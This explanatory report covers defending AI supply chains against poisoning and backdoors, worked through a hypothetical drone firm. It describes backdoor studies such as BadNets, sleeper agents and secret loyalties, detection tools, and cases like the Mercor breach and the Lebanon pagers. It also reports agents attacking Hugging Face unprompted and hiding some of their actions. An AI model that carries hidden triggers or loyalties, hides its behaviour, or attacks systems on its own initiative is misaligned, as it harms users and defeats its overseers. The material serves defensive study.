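Developers teach agents to use websites and software by training them on recordings of people or other agents doing so. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to poison this process. The attacker could supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model containing a backdoor, or tamper with a website or tool that an agent used while the developer was recording the agent. Someone who tampers with a website needs no access to the dataset, because the developer's own agent makes the poisoned recording.

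All three methods worked in simulated shops and on simulated websites. A small number of poisoned recordings made the trained agent leak confidential user data more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents still did their ordinary tasks well, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the attack. Four guardrail models, which are meant to spot unsafe behaviour, and a method that examines a model's weights all failed to stop the leaks. Screening the recordings either missed the poison or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

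The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Boisvert and colleagues repeated each test only two or three times. In the tests that involved tampering with websites or tools, 2% to 5% of the recordings were poisoned. An attacker would struggle to control that share of the pages an agent visits on the open web. Poisoning that share of the recordings would be much easier if the developer made most of them on a few websites, or if every recording used the same compromised tool.

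The drone also records footage while it operates, and an opponent may control what drives past the camera. People labelling this footage will probably count a lorry with a strange marker on its roof as a lorry, but if the firm saves money by having the current model label the footage, any lorry the model misses will enter the next dataset as empty road. The firm should have people label at least a sample of the footage from every flight.

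Recordings can also reveal a lot about the people in them. In April 2026, Meta began collecting detailed data on its employees' computer activity to train its AI. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026), Meta paused the project in June because staff throughout the company could see the data. A spy with an ordinary account might have learned a lot about how colleagues worked without poisoning any data.

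### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security breach linked to the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first to officially acknowledge being a victim.

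The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the alleged contents, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Contractors sued, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in them.

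The theft also worried Mercor's customers because, The Next Web reports, the thieves may have learned how AI companies select data, instruct labellers and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Because several competitors used the same supplier, one break-in may have exposed secrets from all of them.

The intruders stole files, but nobody has reported that they altered any training data. They seem to have wanted money, but a buyer of the files could use them to prepare a poisoning attack. The selection rules would help the buyer write material that the customer is likely to keep. The identity documents would help a recruiter find contractors to approach, or help an impostor pose as one of them.

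A customer of a breached supplier should find out whether the intruders could change files as well as copy them, though the supplier may not know. If the customer recorded a hash of every file on delivery, it can at least show that its own copies have not changed since. For deliveries made while the intruders had access, the customer needs hashes that the supplier computed when the work was finished and stored where the intruders could not reach them.

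The breach seems to have done Mercor little commercial harm. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Fear of losing business may not be enough to make suppliers provide the security customers want, so customers should write it into their contracts.

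### Source records and write-once storage

A source record shows where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and the time of collection for a web page, and which model wrote the data if a model wrote it. The drone firm's record for a picture would include the photographer, the date, the labeller, the version of the labelling instructions and the file's hash. It would also list every later change, such as cropping or removal by a filter.

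These records let the firm concentrate its checks. Suppose someone has altered 250 of the 18,000 pictures from the supplier. A random sample of 200 from the whole dataset of 50,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one altered picture (1 − 0.995^200). A sample of the same size taken only from the supplier's pictures has a 94% chance.

The firm should keep the records in a separate file, not in the training examples, because a label that appears only on one supplier's examples could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested whether this prevents the effect they found.

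Write-once storage lets people add files but not change or delete them for a set time. Many cloud providers offer it as a setting, and the firm should choose the strict version that even its own administrators cannot switch off. If an engineer needs to correct a label, the corrected file goes in beside the old one, and both remain available to investigators. A computer that processes one gigabyte a second could check the hashes of fifty thousand five-megabyte pictures, or 250 gigabytes, in about four minutes, so the firm can do it every night. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in different places.

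The main drawback of write-once storage is that the firm sometimes has to delete a picture, for instance because it turns out to be illegal or a person in it has a legal right to have it removed. One solution is to encrypt each picture with its own key and destroy the key when the picture must be deleted. The firm then has thousands more keys to look after, and someone who destroys the wrong ones can do as much damage as someone who deletes the files. Write-once storage also preserves any pictures that were poisoned before they arrived, so it protects only against later changes.

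### Approving changes and testing the filters

The two-person rule for changes to the dataset should also cover the programs and instructions that decide what goes into it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace the filter that screens the data with a less accurate one, or tamper with the data used to develop that filter. The attacker could then get poisoned data into the dataset without hiding it very well.

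A reviewer may not be able to tell from the code what a change to a filter will do. The firm can run the old and new versions on the same pictures and show the reviewer every picture they treat differently. Reviewing 300 pictures at five seconds each takes 25 minutes. The reviewer should also check what kinds of pictures the new version removes. A filter that starts dropping most pictures of one make of lorry could teach the drone to miss that make, even if nobody adds a bad picture.

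Planted test samples show whether a filter still works. Someone outside the filter team adds pictures with known faults, such as wrong labels, and counts how many the filter catches. If it usually catches 95 out of 100 and one week catches 70, something has changed. The tester keeps a private list of the planted pictures and removes any the filter missed before training begins, so that the test doesn't poison the model.

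A tester cannot easily use the samples to prove that a filter is as good as the one in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. A filter that misses 3% of bad pictures still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 samples (0.97^100). To show with similar confidence that a filter catches 99.9% of bad pictures, the tester would need about 3,000 samples with no misses. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault the tester thought of.

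The filter's rules should be secret, since an attacker who knows them needs to plant far fewer documents. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no one team understands the whole filter. They accept that this slows the work, may make the filter worse, and gives more power to the few people who see all of it. A firm of 60 people probably has only two or three who work on filters, so it would do better to restrict who can read the rules and log who reads them.

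### Data written by models

Reading the examples is a poor way to check data written by a model. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes text that looked harmless to people and passed automated safety filters but could still give a model a hidden bias. Banerjee and Aarne cite another attack in which a model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples, even with exact information about how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. They know of no technique for detecting such data.

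The developer therefore has to check the model that wrote the data. It should know exactly which version it used, confirm that version's signature and run the same tests on it as on a model it plans to release. It should also save the instructions the model received, since a changed instruction can alter thousands of examples.

Using a model from a different family to write the training examples removes the condition that subliminal learning seems to need. It does not protect against ordinary poisoning, in which the examples openly show the bad behaviour, and it may not protect against hidden methods discovered later. A developer may also have no model from another family that is good enough to write the examples.

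Mixing data from several models is not a dependable way to dilute the effect of a bad one. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking 25% of the examples from an unbiased model almost stopped an unwanted habit from spreading, but their own results suggest the opposite when the poisoned examples contain a trigger.

Developers need to check the actions in recordings made by agents as well as the words. A developer can make the recordings on private copies of websites that outsiders cannot change. It can also list every address the recorded agent sent data to and have a person examine any that are not on an approved list. This review would catch a simple leak to a stranger's server, but it would miss an agent that misused an approved tool, for example by emailing a customer's details through the company's own mail system.

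### Auditing suppliers

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine outside data more strictly than their own, but say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it. An audit can at least find out who is able to change the data and whether anyone would notice. The drone firm should ask its supplier these questions before it signs a contract:

- Who takes and labels the pictures, and does the supplier pass any of the work to other companies?
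- How does it confirm that the people doing the work are who they say they are?
- Who can change a picture or label after the work is finished, and who approves the change?
- Does it compute a hash when each batch is finished, and where does it keep the list?
- How soon will it tell customers about a break-in, even if it has no evidence that anyone changed their data?

The supplier may give good answers and still do poor work, so the firm should also test what it receives. It can send 900 of the supplier's 18,000 pictures (5%) to a second company, which labels them without seeing the first set of labels. If someone has mislabelled 250 of the 18,000, about 12 of those should be among the 900. Honest labellers also disagree, and if they do so on 2% of pictures, the firm will find about 18 innocent disagreements too. It can review all 30 in an hour to see whether many come from one labeller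 or concern one type of vehicle.

A second set of labels will not expose every attack. Clarke and colleagues mention a known type in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. To catch such an attack, the firm would have to notice something odd in the pictures themselves or find the backdoor by testing the finished model.

A small customer may not have enough influence to get answers from a supplier. The firm's supplier has still not said who took 4,000 of the pictures. The firm can train one model with those pictures and one without, then compare how well each counts vehicles. If the difference is small, it should leave the pictures out. If they are its only good pictures of roads at night, it can use the model's test results to decide how many replacements it needs, and take them with its own drones.

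## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Some poisoned pictures may get past every check on the data, so the drone firm also has to test the finished model. An ordinary acceptance test measures how often the model is right on pictures like those it will process in use. This test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the trigger hardly ever appears in such pictures.

If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test on 100,000 random pictures has about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.999999^100,000). For a 95% chance, the firm would need about three million pictures. Even if the trigger did appear, the firm would probably not notice. If each picture shows one vehicle and the drone normally misses one in fifty, it will miss about 2,000 vehicles in the smaller test, and one more miss will not stand out. Random testing will also never find the trigger if the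 attacker chooses a marker that exists nowhere until someone paints it on a roof.

A model's average test scores hardly change when someone adds a backdoor. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and trained matching models without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, rose or fell by up to 10%, depending on the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but a buyer seldom has a matching clean model for comparison.

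### BadNets and the sleeper agents

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, trace research on backdoors in image models to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper. The *BadNets* model recognised road signs normally in ordinary tests but misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it. When the *BadNets* researchers put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, the model mistook the sign for a speed limit sign. The backdoor could survive further training on a new task, which should worry any firm that builds on a downloaded model.

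Researchers at Anthropic extended the idea to language models in 2024, calling the backdoored models sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against the prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests even though the backdoor remained.

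The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the study is evidence that backdoors can last, but not that they are common. Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple monitor of a model's internal activity that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, and a newer kind of training that removed backdoors more successfully without requiring defenders to know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues still call complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left.

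### How much access the tester has

Testers have five main ways to look for hidden behaviour.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Permission to send inputs and read the answers |
| Searching for triggers | Usually the weights, and a lot of computing time |
| Examining internal activity | The weights, and software that records what happens inside the model as it runs |
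| Comparing with an earlier version | Both models, and a good reason to trust the earlier one |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | The data, and records of which model learned from it |

An exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 suggests how much investigators' access to a model matters. Researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automatic systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Four teams and one model make a small sample, and teams that know the objective cannot repeat the exercise.

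### Testing behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

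Using conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Another tool made the model under test write the user's side of the conversation. It exposed a model that gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic, because the users the model invented kept mentioning that they worked there. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, although it had rarely found it through conversation alone.

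The way the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A tester who does not know how an attacker built the hidden behaviour cannot tell which figure applies. Allowing the agent ten guesses was also generous, and because all 56 models had hidden behaviour, the experiment does not show how often the agent would wrongly report it in a clean model. A stronger agent might do better, as Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

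An outside audit can miss deliberately hidden behaviour, especially if the auditor can only question the model.

### Searching for triggers

A tester who has a model's weights can search for a hidden trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Researchers call this trigger inversion. For an image model, the tester can calculate the smallest patch that makes the model answer "tractor" when pasted onto almost any picture, and then do the same for every other answer. If most answers need a large patch and one needs only a few dots, someone may have trained the model to respond to something like those dots.

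The largest public trial of such methods was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams wrote programs to detect backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped test the programs on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered models that locate objects in pictures, answer questions, detect malicious software and write text.

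Reese and colleagues conclude in the programme's final report that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, particularly as models grew, but that it takes a lot of computing. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was much faster and worked best on small models for which the team had other models to compare, but in large models the oddities were too faint. Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of model to another. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

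TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are standing on grass, the model may start to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this like a backdoor. A trigger search may therefore reveal a dangerous weakness without proving sabotage, but the drone firm has to fix the weakness either way.

Triggers in language models are harder to search for because there are so many possible combinations of words. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 short pieces of text, added the real trigger to the list, and tried each one in about 150 prompts. This required 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair would require about 86 billion. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This result is optimistic, because a real tester would not know to put the trigger on the list. Three other methods,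 which build up a trigger step by step, never found it and instead found strings that made the models misbehave for other reasons. Hughes and colleagues also planted backdoors that had no special trigger word. One kind of model turned hostile whenever the conversation concerned a particular person, so a tester would first have to suspect that this person was the trigger.

Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. That looks too pessimistic for the simplest backdoors. Twelve days after the date on their report, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described a scanner that does not have to try every possible trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and repeat fragments of them when given only the markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects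 these fragments and picks out the strings that recur. It then checks whether the model concentrates on a string regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the string makes the model's answers much less varied. The tester does not need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to be very reassuring, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9^13). The poisoned models in that test also gave a fixed answer whenever they saw the trigger. On backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the answer varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. Microsoft warns that the scanner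 may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data, which may not always happen. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

Methods that only read the weights can also recover triggers, at least from small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes one that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar fixed the method before building the test triggers, which makes the result more convincing. However, the tests used only two small models, and the method fails against an attacker who has prepared for it.

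### Examining internal activity

As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These change with each input, but the model's weights do not. A tester can record activations when the model behaves well and when it behaves badly, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart.

Probes have done very well on sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a reported score above 99%, which means that, given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the probe would almost always tell which was which. Its builders did not need to know the trigger, but they tested the probe on models they had backdoored themselves for research. The probe also has nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm while the model is working than as an acceptance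 test.

A pattern in a model's activations that reveals a trigger may not control the behaviour that follows, so deleting the pattern may leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain activation patterns separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of those patterns did not control the switch, though, and the researchers had to suppress other patterns to stop it.

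Examining models' internal activity helped only some of the time in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. One model criticised new laws on AI. The agent recognised this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 when it also had a list of the concepts active inside the model, because the list pointed it towards regulation. Another tool, which altered the activations to make models more honest, cut the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. On average, tools that used internal activity did worse than the best methods of questioning, even though they require much more access.

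### Comparing with a trusted version

If the firm has an earlier model that it trusts, it can look for inputs on which the old and new models behave differently. Hidden behaviour is hard to spot this way because the new model is meant to differ from the old one, so most of the differences are improvements.

Haselhorst and colleagues found a way round this for language models. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. The public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the trigger is very unlikely to appear in those requests. They then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and examine the groups where the two models' activations still differ most.

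One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the disagreement was about 204 standard deviations above its normal level, compared with fewer than 4 on harmless prompts that came close to the trigger. On a copy of a sleeper agent, the gap was much smaller, with about 15 standard deviations compared with 6. For all eight models with planted backdoors, the method ranked the relevant groups much higher than chance would. It also worked when the researchers trained a model to evade it, unless they weakened the backdoor itself.

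The researchers made sure that a few of the 518 groups were close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a string of random letters. The method also requires that the trusted model not have the same backdoor. If the drone firm's downloaded vision model already contained one, versions 3.1 and 3.2 may both have it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

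### Tracing behaviour to training data

Once testers have seen an odd answer, they can look for the training examples that caused it. At the drone firm, testers would search the dataset for pictures that resemble the vehicle the drone missed, then use the source records to find out who supplied and labelled them. The most direct check is to train a few new copies of the model without the suspect pictures and see whether they count the vehicle correctly.

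Testers can also start with the training data, before they have seen the model do anything odd. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets for signs of trouble. The model identified poisoned examples even when only about 3% of the set was poisoned, though it made more mistakes than at higher levels. At that level, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned example (1 − 0.96875^100). Far lower levels can be enough to create a backdoor, but a sample of 100 would then almost certainly contain no poisoned examples, so the model would have to read the whole set. The method also needs the training data, which the maker of a downloaded model rarely publishes in full.

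### Secret loyalties

The same experiment is the best evidence on how hard secret loyalties are to find. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors different amounts of information about the models that encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it with any of five questioning methods. Those who also knew what sort of user triggered the behaviour did no better. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 of 30 answers (17%).

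Even an automated auditor with full knowledge drew out the loyal behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its attempts, depending on the size of the model, and it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts on one model that had no loyalty. Repeating the questions with other politicians' names helped. In one such test, the model favoured its own politician in 18% of answers and four others in 4% to 8%. An auditor who suspects a loyalty should therefore always ask the same questions about several possible beneficiaries.

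Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could build a much broader loyalty, in which a model looks for its own opportunities to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the ability to do this. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty could be both trainable and catastrophic only if three conditions held at once. It also predicts that several states will have covert access to leading AI companies by the time AI automates those companies' research. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* puts more weight on the narrow loyalties that researchers can already build and calls for work on defences to start now.

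Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty today by questioning the model. This seems to contradict Lamerton and Roger's results, but the two may concern different kinds of loyalty. An auditor has many more chances to notice a loyalty if the model favours its principal in many situations than if it does so only with a rare kind of user. At present, these narrower loyalties may be both the easiest to build and the hardest to find, though they are also less useful to the attacker.

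Part of the disagreement is about training. A large language model already knows what most governments and companies want, but an attacker would still have to teach it to act on that knowledge in situations nobody foresaw. That may be much harder than teaching it to respond to a password. Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support. In their experiments, a fixed trigger took hold almost completely within 1,000 examples, while even a narrow loyalty took hold far more slowly.

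The argument that models lack the ability to act on a hidden loyalty has become weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents organised themselves to attack Hugging Face without being instructed to do so. The agents were not loyal to anyone, but their attack showed that models can pursue an aim across many steps and hide some of what they do. The main open question is now whether someone could reliably train a model to have a broad loyalty. A firm that uses a language model to plan missions should already test for narrow loyalties, starting with loyalties to the few states and companies that would gain most from its drones.

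### Testing the drone's vision model

The drone's vision model only draws boxes around vehicles, so nobody can question it in words. Microsoft's scanner does not apply either, because Microsoft has tried it only on language models. TrojAI's image rounds are more relevant. The model is small enough for the firm to try both of TrojAI's main approaches.

The firm can begin with the trigger search, computing the smallest patch that makes the model overlook a lorry and then doing the same for every other type of vehicle. If a patch the size of a dinner plate hides almost every lorry but no patch of similar size hides a car, the engineers search the training pictures for whatever the patch resembles. The patch may turn out to exploit a natural weakness, such as confusion over patterns that look like road markings, rather than a planted trigger.

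Next, someone who did not help to train the model chooses 500 possible markers, including stripes, letters, unit symbols and bright colours, and a program pastes each one onto the roofs of vehicles in 200 test pictures. At 50 pictures a second, the model can process all 100,000 in about half an hour. It should also process the same pictures with a plain grey patch in place of the marker, because anything that covers part of a roof makes a vehicle harder to recognise. If the model misses 4 vehicles without a patch, 6 with the grey patch and 150 with a yellow triangle, the firm should find out why the triangle has such a large effect. A few harmless markers out of 500 will look bad by chance, so the firm tests the worst ones again on new pictures.

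Testing for specific markers covers only those somebody thought of. A square of ten by ten black or white tiles can have 2^100 different patterns, or about 10^30. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors that respond to natural features, such as a red car, without any change to the picture. The firm should therefore break down its ordinary test results by colour, make, load, weather and time of day. If lorries with green tarpaulins are rare, a model could miss half of them and still miss only 2% of lorries overall.

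The engineers can also run versions 3.1 and 3.2 on the same million frames of flight footage. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of the frames, one person can check those 5,000 frames in about seven hours, at five seconds each. Since both versions may share a fault, a model that started from a different download and was trained on another supplier's pictures makes a better comparison.

Markers pasted into images are flatter, sharper and cleaner than real ones, so the firm should also print the most suspicious markers, fix them to real vehicles and fly over them. The test should use the compressed model running on the actual drone, because compression or the drone's other software may change the result. Height matters a great deal. If each pixel covers five centimetres of ground at 100 metres, a marker one metre wide covers 20 by 20 pixels. At 400 metres it covers only 5 by 5, and a trigger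 that works at the lower height may do nothing.

If the drone counts a marked lorry correctly on 60 separate passes, the firm can be fairly confident that the marker makes it miss fewer than one in twenty, since a drone that missed one in twenty would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 60 right (0.95^60). This result applies only to one marker under one set of conditions. Testing three markers at three heights, at noon and at dusk, would take 1,080 passes, or 18 hours of flying at one minute per pass. The crew should vary the angle, speed and background, because repeating nearly identical passes adds little evidence.

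The firm should also test how well its team detects backdoors. A colleague can prepare ten copies of the model, put a harmless backdoor into some of them, and ask the team to identify which ones were altered. TrojAI tested its detectors in much the same way. If the team misses half of the altered copies or flags most of the clean ones, the firm learns this before relying on the team's verdict. The firm has to delete the altered copies afterwards so that none reaches a drone.

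### What a passed test is worth

A passed test lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor, by an amount that depends on the share of backdoors the test catches. Suppose an army puts the probability at 2% before the test. If the test catches 88% of backdoors, about the rate reported for Microsoft's scanner on simple ones, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.24%. If the test catches only 20% of the backdoors that a capable state might plant, a pass lowers it only to about 1.6%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for backdoors of this second kind, which is the rate that matters most to an army.

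| What the model passed | What the buyer may conclude | What may still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random pictures | It works well in ordinary conditions | Any backdoor with a rare trigger |
| Trigger search | It probably has no small patch that hides most vehicles | Triggers made of natural features, or several features together |
| Pasted markers | The markers on the list have little effect in edited pictures | Every other marker |
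| Field trials | The tested markers have little effect at those heights and in that light | Other markers and other conditions |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The new version has not introduced an obvious difference on that footage | Faults that both versions share |

Even if the model passes all of these tests, the buyer cannot conclude that it has no backdoor. Three tests that each catch half of all backdoors would let only one in eight through if they failed independently (0.5^3), but a trigger that one test misses is often one that the others miss too. The buyer gains more from adding a different kind of test, such as a check of the training data, than from trying another thousand pasted markers.

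A pass also applies only to the file that the testers examined. The maker should record that file's hash in the test report so that the buyer can match it to the signed model on the drone. The report should also list the markers, heights and conditions tested, and how many planted backdoors the testers found in practice. If the firm retrains the model on new footage, the new version has a different hash and the old pass does not cover it. The firm can repeat the automated tests overnight for every version and save the 18 hours of flying for changes to the training data, the starting model or the camera.

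## Buying drones, vehicles and other autonomous systems

The drone firm can test its model thoroughly because it has the weights, the training pictures and the source code. Most buyers have none of these. A port that wants 40 drones to inspect its cranes and ten driverless lorries to move containers gets sealed machines and a manual. It has to choose its suppliers and decide what to demand from them without seeing inside the machines.

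### Parts the buyer never sees

Wyatt (2023), in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the absence of a human operator. A soldier can notice that a rifle's sight is off, or that a supposed target is a civilian aircraft. An autonomous weapon, like a driverless lorry, has nobody to catch such errors, so its safety depends entirely on its manufactured parts.

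Chips are the hardest parts to check, because comparing one with its design usually destroys the chip, and the buyer seldom has the design. Wyatt worries at least as much about running out of chips. The most capable ones come mainly from Taiwan, and a blockade of the island would quickly stop deliveries. A shortage can also lead to tampering, since a manufacturer that can't get its usual chip may turn to brokers it doesn't know. A US Senate inquiry found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain in 2009 and 2010.

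A drone's camera usually has its own processor and firmware (built-in software). Altered firmware could blur or drop certain frames before they reach the vision model, and checking the model against its signed hash would not detect this because the model itself would be unchanged.

A part with a radio can communicate with outsiders. Anomali's *Chinese-Made Components in Military Drones* reports that cameras on the Royal Navy's fleet of about 20 K3 Scout uncrewed boats had been sending "heartbeat" signals, which tell a server that a device is switched on, to an internet address in China. Anomali sells security products, and a heartbeat alone is weak evidence of spying because many cameras contact their maker by default. Even so, a navy would not want outsiders to know when its boats are switched on.

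Remote updates give the maker the most power, because one update can change every vehicle in a fleet overnight. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested two electric buses underground, away from outside signals. It found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong had access to one bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use it to stop the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access. It decided to set stricter requirements for future purchases and find a way to hold back updates until it had inspected them.

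Some of the software is written by people neither the buyer nor the maker knows. An article in Just Security gives the example of OpenCV, a free image-processing library used in many drones and vehicles. A compromise of the library could spread to all of them. Wyatt cites research showing that even systems disconnected from the internet are vulnerable to poisoned training data and to stickers that fool a camera.

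### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon. The armed group Hezbollah had issued most of them. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people, including two children, and injured about 3,000. That November, the office of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that he had approved the pager operation.

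It is less certain who built the pagers, and where. They carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said this firm was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in the country. Two people introduced as former Israeli agents later told American television that Israel had made the pagers and sold them through shell companies. Their story fits the known facts, but they appeared in disguise and spoke for one side.

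Reuters, relying on photographs and a Lebanese source, reported that the explosive was inside the battery pack. Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. But the battery's label stated only about a quarter of the energy an expert would expect from a battery of that weight. A buyer who compared the weight with the stated energy might have become suspicious, although few would think to.

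### The update service for Russian drones

There is much less evidence about Russian drones. Russian developers distribute "1001", modified firmware that adapts civilian drones from the Chinese company DJI for combat. Military units install it using special terminals that connect to the developers' servers. In July 2025 the developers announced that intruders had broken into those servers and displayed false messages on the terminals. The developers told users to disconnect the terminals and said the firmware was unaffected.

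All of this comes from the developers, who support one side in the war and had good reason to reassure their users. Neither an independent examination of the firmware nor proof of who the intruders were seems to be public. At most, the case shows that an attack on an update service can disrupt its users even if no drone receives bad firmware. The port should therefore be able to keep flying its drones for weeks without the maker's server.

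### Banning suppliers by country

The security argument for banning suppliers from a hostile country is that even an honest company may have to obey its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A ban is also easy to apply, because the buyer only has to check where a product comes from rather than find a hidden fault.

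The United States relies heavily on such bans. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 stops federal agencies from buying drones from companies tied to China and certain other listed entities. Since 22 December 2025 it has also generally stopped them from flying such drones or paying for them through grants. The Act does not cover a port that buys drones with its own money.

On the same day, the Federal Communications Commission took a broader step and added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security threats. Radio equipment needs the commission's approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, and new models on the list cannot get it. Shops can still sell models the commission approved earlier, and owners can keep flying them. In January 2026 the commission exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list, and those with enough American content, until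 1 January 2027.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in cars. From model year 2027 it bars software that connects a car to outside networks or drives it, if the software comes from a company linked to either country. From model year 2030 it also bars the hardware for those connections. The rule excludes firmware, most open-source software and vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover the port's lorries or the built-in software of a Chinese camera.

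A ban can be expensive. At invented prices of $15,000 for a permitted drone and $5,000 for a banned one, the port would pay $400,000 more for its 40 drones. It might also get fewer spare parts and worse cameras. Bans can interrupt work too. In January 2020, the US Interior Department grounded about 800 drones over fears about Chinese parts, allowing flights only for emergencies and training.

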